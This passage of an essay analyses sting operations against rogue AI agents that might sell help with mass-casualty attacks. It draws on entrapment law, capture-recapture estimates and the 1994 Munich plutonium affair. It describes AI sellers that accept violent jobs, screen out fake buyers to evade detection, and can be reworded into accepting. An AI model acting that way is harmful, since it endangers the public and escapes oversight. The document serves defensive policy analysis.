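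Copying would make selection stronger. If the survivors copied themselves each year until there were 100 sellers again, about 95 of them would be careful by the third year. A human seller can't pass on his caution so exactly. The careful sellers might also be better at the work, in which case the stings would have removed those least able to carry out an attack. But careless sellers are most likely to answer a stranger, so removing them would protect most against a client who knows nobody in the market.

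A fall in acceptances could therefore mean that there are fewer willing sellers, that those left are more cautious, or that sellers have moved somewhere defenders can't reach them. A cautious seller that refuses 90% of fakes but only 5% of genuine clients is much more dangerous than one that refuses 90% of everyone, because it avoids most stings while still serving nearly all the genuine clients who approach it.

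Defenders could use the log of a captured seller to tell those two cases apart. It would contain the offers the seller had received, and defenders could mark the ones they had sent. Suppose the seller had refused 45 of 50 known fakes. If it had also refused 9 of the 10 other offers, it was cautious with everyone. If it had accepted 9 of those 10, it was good at recognising stings, provided those offers came from genuine clients and not from another agency or a fraudster. One log would be weak evidence, and captured sellers may be worse at screening than those still free.

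To find out whether the sellers had moved, defenders could send the same accounts an ordinary, nonviolent job. A seller that takes that job but refuses the violent one can still be reached, and is either cautious or unwilling. If most accounts no longer answer anyone, the sellers may have shut down or gone elsewhere. Messages on the devices of arrested clients could then show whether people were still hiring sellers through private introductions.

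To estimate how many sellers remain, defenders need a second way of finding them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If stings identify 40 sellers, hosting records identify 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100.

Suppose that a year later stings identify only 10 sellers. If hosting records still identify 30, with 3 on both lists, the estimate is again 100, so there are as many sellers as before but they have become harder to catch with stings. If hosting records identify only 8, with 2 on both lists, the estimate falls to 40. An overlap of two or three is too small for a reliable estimate, and the estimate will be too low if careless sellers tend to appear on both lists.

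Defenders could also start stings in some randomly chosen markets and delay them in others, then compare how long willing sellers stay active and how many new ones appear in each group. If sellers disappeared from the first group and turned up in the second, the stings would have moved the trade without reducing it.

Existing surveys of human sellers can't settle the matter because each covers only one point in time. The gun sellers in the Chicago prison survey dealt mostly with people they knew. Undercover police may have made them cautious, or they may always have traded that way while less cautious sellers went to prison earlier.

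## When a sting creates the offence it finds

A fake buyer can sometimes get someone to agree to a crime when no genuine client would have succeeded. *The Political Economy of Entrapment* (McAdams, 2005) gives the example of Amy Lively, a 21-year-old in Washington State with no criminal record. Weeks after attempting suicide, she went to a meeting for recovering addicts and met a man who was secretly a police informant looking for targets there. She later moved in with him. He asked her to sell cocaine to a friend, who was actually one of the officers supervising him, and she did so twice. Lively said the informant had pestered her every day for two weeks, while he said the sale was her idea.

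Lively claimed entrapment, a defence in American law for people whom the government induced to commit a crime. Inducement means doing more than providing an opportunity. McAdams (2007), in *Reforming Entrapment Doctrine in United States v Hollingsworth*, quotes a list of inducements that includes persuasion, threats, harassment, promises of reward, and appeals to need, sympathy or friendship. Most American courts apply a subjective test, under which the defence fails if the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. Others apply an objective test, which depends on whether the police went too far. The jury rejected Lively's claim under the subjective test. The state's supreme court let that decision stand but overturned her conviction because the operation had violated her right to due process.

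A rogue AI agent will never stand trial, but it can still agree to an offer only because of how the offer was worded. The printer-toner experiment showed that a few words can change what a language model will do. A fake buyer who keeps rewording an offer may eventually get the agent to accept when it would have refused any real client.

### Offenders who might never have offended

McAdams calls people who also commit the crime outside stings true offenders, and people who never would false offenders. He adds a third class, probabilistic offenders, who might commit the crime if the right opportunity came along. For example, someone might launder money only if a stranger offered him a quick fortune to do it.

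Catching false offenders does not increase deterrence. In McAdams's example, 100 people commit a crime each year and the police catch ten of them. A sting catches six more people. An offender's chance of arrest rises from 10% to 16% if all six are true offenders, but stays at 10% if all six are false offenders, because the police are no better at catching the people who actually commit the crime.

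When a crime is rare, most of those caught in a sting may be people who would not otherwise have committed it, even if the offer tempts few of those who receive it. Suppose one person in 1,000 would commit the crime without a sting, and the police make the offer to 1,000 people at random. The one true offender accepts, and so do 5% of the others, or about 50 people. About 98% of those who accept would therefore not have offended without the sting.

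Repeating the offer makes this worse. Suppose one AI agent in 1,000 would accept any mass-casualty offer, and the other 999 each have a 1% chance of accepting each time a fake buyer tries a new wording. About ten of the 999 would accept on the first attempt, and about 182 would have accepted at least once after twenty attempts, if their answers are independent.

Those 182 agents are probabilistic offenders, since they might also accept a genuine client's offer by chance. But they are no more dangerous than the 817 that refused twenty times, because all 999 have the same 1% chance of accepting the next offer. Shutting down the 182 would remove less than a fifth of the danger from chance acceptances. A defender would do better to learn what makes this kind of agent accept, and whether it would then do the work.

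McAdams points out that a police officer who has spent a month gaining a target's trust will often find it quicker to make the offer more tempting than to start again with someone else. An AI persona can start a new conversation with almost no effort, so it has less reason to persist with one target. It might still do so if its developers trained it to get as many acceptances as possible.

Levanon, in *The Law of Police Entrapment*, argues that entrapment usually makes an offence more likely, rejecting the common defence that stings only change when and where a crime happens. Chiao, in *Policing Entrapment*, is more concerned about the power of the authorities. If most people are probabilistic offenders, who may or may not offend when tempted, authorities that control how often and how strongly people are tempted can turn ordinary people into criminals.

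### Offering no more than the market would

Allen, Luttrell and Kreeger (1999) think courts should stop asking about predisposition. They argue that everyone except a saint is predisposed to crime at some price, so predisposition can't distinguish one defendant from another. They would ask instead whether the police offered more than the real criminal market does. If the police offer a destitute man $100,000 to commit a minor crime, his acceptance is very weak evidence of how he would respond to the usual reward.

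The test proposed by Allen and colleagues covers emotional pressure as well as money. In a 1958 case, an informant in treatment for addiction repeatedly asked a fellow patient, Sherman, to get him heroin, until Sherman gave in. A real addict would have gone to another supplier, so Allen and colleagues conclude that the informant applied more pressure than Sherman would have faced in the real market.

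That reasoning depends on heroin being easy to find. When sellers are scarce, a genuine client may well go back to one that refused, particularly if software writes the messages. Jason Siesser, for example, kept writing to his seller after his first order failed to arrive. Twenty attempts might therefore be realistic for an AI seller, but defenders would need evidence from arrested clients to show that.

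Price is harder to judge, because mass-casualty attacks have no going rate. Jesse Korff sold a dose of poison for $1,500, while Iraqi agents reportedly offered $2 billion for a nuclear warhead. Allen and colleagues suggest that police could testify about prices in the markets they investigate, but nobody could do that for mass-casualty attacks.

The size of an offer affects how much an acceptance matters. Suppose 50 agents would take a mass-casualty job only for $1 million, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of getting that offer from a genuine client. Together they would take an average of 0.05 genuine jobs a year. A single agent that would accept $10,000, and has a 10% chance a year of getting a genuine offer of that size, would take an average of 0.1. Shutting down that one agent would prevent more attacks on average than shutting down the other 50.

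Defenders may still have reason to make some exceptional offers. McAdams notes that if the law protected everyone who accepted a "golden opportunity" from the police, people could safely accept every such opportunity. Replying to a similar argument, Allen and colleagues say that offers above the market rate would show criminals who the police were. Both problems could arise with AI sellers, so defenders might want to vary what their fake buyers offer, within the range that a real client could pay.

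### Willing but unable

Offering the market price is not enough on its own, because a real criminal might never have hired the target. McAdams illustrates this with an orthodontist, Pickard, and a farmer, Hollingsworth, who tried to become international financiers but attracted no customers. When they advertised a foreign banking licence for sale, a US customs agent answered and eventually got Pickard to launder $200,000. A federal appeals court ruled 6–5 that the government had entrapped them. They were clearly willing, but the majority thought no real criminal would have trusted such beginners with his money. Another appeals court has rejected this approach, so willingness alone may be enough to defeat an entrapment defence elsewhere.

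The case of Hemant Lakhani is closer to a mass-casualty sting. He agreed to sell missiles to an undercover agent who posed as a terrorist planning to shoot down passenger planes. Lakhani claimed he could supply almost anything, including a submarine, but after a year he had failed to get a single missile. The FBI then arranged for undercover Russian operatives to sell him one. He received a 47-year sentence, although the chief prosecutor admitted he did not know whether Lakhani could ever have bought missiles on his own.

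An AI seller might also agree to work it can't do. If a fake buyer then supplies the missing knowledge, tools or contacts, the sting has created the ability as well as the offence. Richard Posner, who wrote the Hollingsworth opinion, distinguished this from supplying something a criminal could easily get elsewhere, such as a boat for a smuggler. Rented computing would be like the boat, since a seller could get it from anyone, but specialist help would not.

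An AI agent's inability to commit the offence is less reassuring than an orthodontist's, because the agent could soon move to a better model. Defenders would still have good reason not to help it at all.

### If nobody goes to prison

Courts limit entrapment partly because a conviction can take away years of someone's freedom. Defenders who only want to remove a dangerous system might reasonably care less about how they found it. Similarly, a carmaker recalls cars whose brakes fail in extreme cold, even if few drivers face those conditions.

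McAdams makes the related point that imprisoning ten people who each have a 50% chance of committing a crime would prevent five crimes on average. For mass killing, a far smaller probability could justify action. An agent with a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping to kill 1,000 people would cause an average of one death every ten years, and the only loss from shutting it down might be the agent's own unspent funds. The agent is also outside anyone's lawful control, so the authorities may have good reason to shut it down whatever it says to a fake buyer.

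This argument assumes that investigating an acceptance costs very little. If each investigation costs $5,000, the bill for chance acceptances would rise from $50,000 for the ten after one attempt to $910,000 for the 182 after twenty attempts. Investigators handling those cases would have less time for the agent that accepts every offer. And if persistent fake buyers can get a yes from almost any agent, an agent gains nothing by refusing, so the stings no longer deter.

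Fake buyers would also approach some lawful agents by mistake. Suppose defenders contact 10,000 agents that appear to have no owner, but 500 of them belong to businesses. If each of those 500 has a 1% chance of accepting any given offer, one offer to each would implicate about five of them, and twenty offers to each would implicate about 91. A hosting company that acted on those answers could shut down a firm's customer service or accounts because of a conversation the firm knew nothing about.

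McAdams also warns that officials could use stings against political enemies or unpopular groups. A government could similarly embarrass a foreign AI developer by making the same request to copies of its model until one agreed, then publishing only that answer.

Entrapment matters very little when defenders only want to watch one rogue copy or block its account, but much more when they want to act against a whole lineage or its suspected owner. They could account for this by recording every sting attempt, including those the agent refuses.

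### Evidence that stings can add to crime

Stings can cause real crimes outside the operation, even if the offence inside it harms nobody. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that several well-conducted studies found an increase in the targeted crime when police used decoys or bait, or bought and sold stolen goods. One careful study of two projects found no increase, so the effect probably depends on the crime and the place.

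When police pose as sellers of stolen goods, in bars for example, a remarkably high proportion of ordinary people are willing to buy. Many would not have bought stolen goods without the offer. The Appeal's *The Dangers of Police Created Crime* (2020), an advocacy report, describes officers who asked drug users to help them buy drugs and then arrested the users as dealers. Both tactics create offences, but the police control what changes hands.

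Stings in which police buy stolen goods are riskier, because somebody has to steal the goods first. McAdams notes that officers can pose as dealers in stolen goods for months, and that police never identify some of the victims. The sting may therefore encourage thefts from people who have nothing to do with it. A sting on an AI seller would carry the same risk whenever the seller had to obtain something to complete the order.

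### The Munich plutonium affair

On 10 August 1994, police at Munich airport seized 363.4 grams of plutonium that had arrived in a suitcase on a Lufthansa flight from Moscow. They arrested a Colombian and two Spaniards. The supposed buyers included an undercover officer from the Bavarian police and an employee of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, who worked with a BND informant called "Rafa".

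Journalists began to report that the authorities had staged the seizure, which had at first looked like a triumph. In April 1995 parliament summoned the government's intelligence coordinator to say whether BND agents had posed as rich foreign buyers looking for plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Spy Chief Under Fire Over Alleged Plutonium Sting* (1995). A former Spanish policeman who had worked for the BND claimed it had offered large sums to any Spanish criminal who could smuggle Russian plutonium into Germany, according to RFE/RL's *Germany* (1997). In the same report, the coordinator and the head of the BND said that agents in Spain had simply heard that a group in Munich had stolen plutonium and was looking for buyers.

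The final report of the Bundestag's inquiry, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des 1. Untersuchungsausschusses nach Artikel 44 des Grundgesetzes* (1998), summarises the criminal court's findings. The sellers had first offered plutonium in Madrid of their own accord. The court could not rule out that informants had then pushed them to do the deal in Munich, and it found a "classic" police provocation there. The police showed the sellers a bank's confirmation that $276 million was available. When the Colombian courier came back from Moscow without the plutonium, the undercover team pressed him to go again. The court called this pressure intense but permissible, because the men were already willing. It sentenced them to terms of three to four and a half years.

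The inquiry's majority also concluded that the authorities had not unlawfully provoked the crime and that the men had been fully prepared to commit it. In their dissenting report, the opposition Social Democrats accused the security services of bringing the deal about. The Greens, also in opposition, called nuclear smuggling the result of deliberate provocation. Statewatch's *Germany* cites officials from other European governments who thought aggressive stings had created an artificial demand for nuclear material.

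In McAdams's terms, the three men look like probabilistic offenders. They had brought a three-gram sample from Moscow before the Bavarian police opened their investigation, so they had some access to plutonium. But a genuine buyer might never have appeared, and few buyers could have shown them $276 million. The inquiry's instructions included finding out whether there had been any real demand for the material.

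The sting did remove plutonium from circulation, but the Los Angeles Times (1996) pointed out that a plane crash could have scattered it over a wide area, although the inquiry's majority thought the flight had not endangered anyone. The original supplier escaped. Germany's federal police had their own informant among the sellers in Madrid, but neither they nor the Bavarian police noticed that their investigations were connected.

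### How false demand could create AI sellers

Fake offers encourage sellers that believe them, though they deter sellers that suspect a sting. Suppose 100 sellers share ten genuine offers a year, each worth $10,000 in profit. Each seller can expect $1,000 a year, so it won't spend $20,000 preparing for the work. If defenders add 990 fake offers, each seller receives ten offers a year. A seller that believes they are all genuine would expect $100,000 a year, so the preparation would seem worthwhile.

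A seller that believed every offer was real would then have good reason to prepare. One that expected to lose $90,000 in each sting would prepare only if it thought fewer than 8% of the offers were fake. Secret stings could therefore attract sellers to a market they would otherwise have ignored. Before sending fake offers in large numbers, defenders could reduce this danger by announcing that they run stings.

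Advance payments would make the demand look more convincing. If each of the 1,000 buyers paid a $1,000 deposit, defenders would supply $990,000 of the $1 million entering the market. Much of it might go to fraudsters, but some would buy computing for agents that really could help with an attack. The Munich team's bank confirmation avoided this problem because the sellers couldn't spend it, but they still learned from it that plutonium could be worth a fortune.

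A seller may also start work before defenders can intervene, and may recruit others. If 40 sellers accept fake offers and each asks three more agents or people for help, the sting produces 120 further requests that defenders don't control. Some could reach people who had never considered such work.

The Munich police could at least seize the plutonium. An AI seller might produce research or plans that did not exist before the fake buyer asked for them, and it would still have them afterwards. This is another reason for defenders to end the sting as soon as the seller accepts.

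### What undercover officers may do

*The Possible World Defense* (Blog of the APA, 2019) points out that officers in a sting often do things that would otherwise be illegal. Countries differ in how they control this. In the United States the main check is the entrapment defence, which a defendant can raise only after an arrest. In 2005, FBI guidelines also required either a reasonable indication that the target was involved in the proposed kind of crime, or an opportunity designed to attract only people predisposed to that crime. At that time the US Supreme Court had never overturned a conviction because an undercover operation violated due process.

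McAdams describes other approaches as they stood in 2005. Courts in Canada and the United Kingdom could halt a prosecution, while those in Australia and New Zealand could exclude the evidence. Australia's highest court did so in a case where the police had broken the law by importing heroin. Some countries did not formally exempt undercover officers from criminal liability. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled that the right to a fair trial limits the use of undercover agents.

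Rules against a sting do not always prevent it. According to the Los Angeles Times, German regulations in force in 1994 specifically banned this sort of nuclear sting. FECL's *Three Men Sentenced in Munich Plutonium Trial* (1995) reports that prosecutors did not charge the BND's undercover agents, and that critics saw this as unlimited permission for such operations.

All these rules developed around human officers and suspects. American law generally recognises no defence of entrapment by a private party, so if a private company's persona persuades someone to commit a crime, a court may have to decide whether the company was acting for the government. Allen and colleagues think the law should recognise such a defence, since an excessive offer reveals equally little about a person whoever makes it. Software could also find its own way to persuade targets, without any officer's approval, or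 contact an agent in a country where the approach itself was a crime. It is unclear who would be responsible in either case.

Testing whether a suspect was disposed to commit a crime before a sting began could be easier with an AI seller than with a person. In 1992 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer who ordered child sexual abuse images after government agents had written to him for 26 months under false names. Prosecutors had to show that he was disposed to commit the crime before the first letter, and the court found that they had not. Nobody could test how Jacobson would have responded to a simple offer without the letters. If defenders captured an AI seller along with a copy saved before the sting, they could test how often that copy accepted one ordinary offer.
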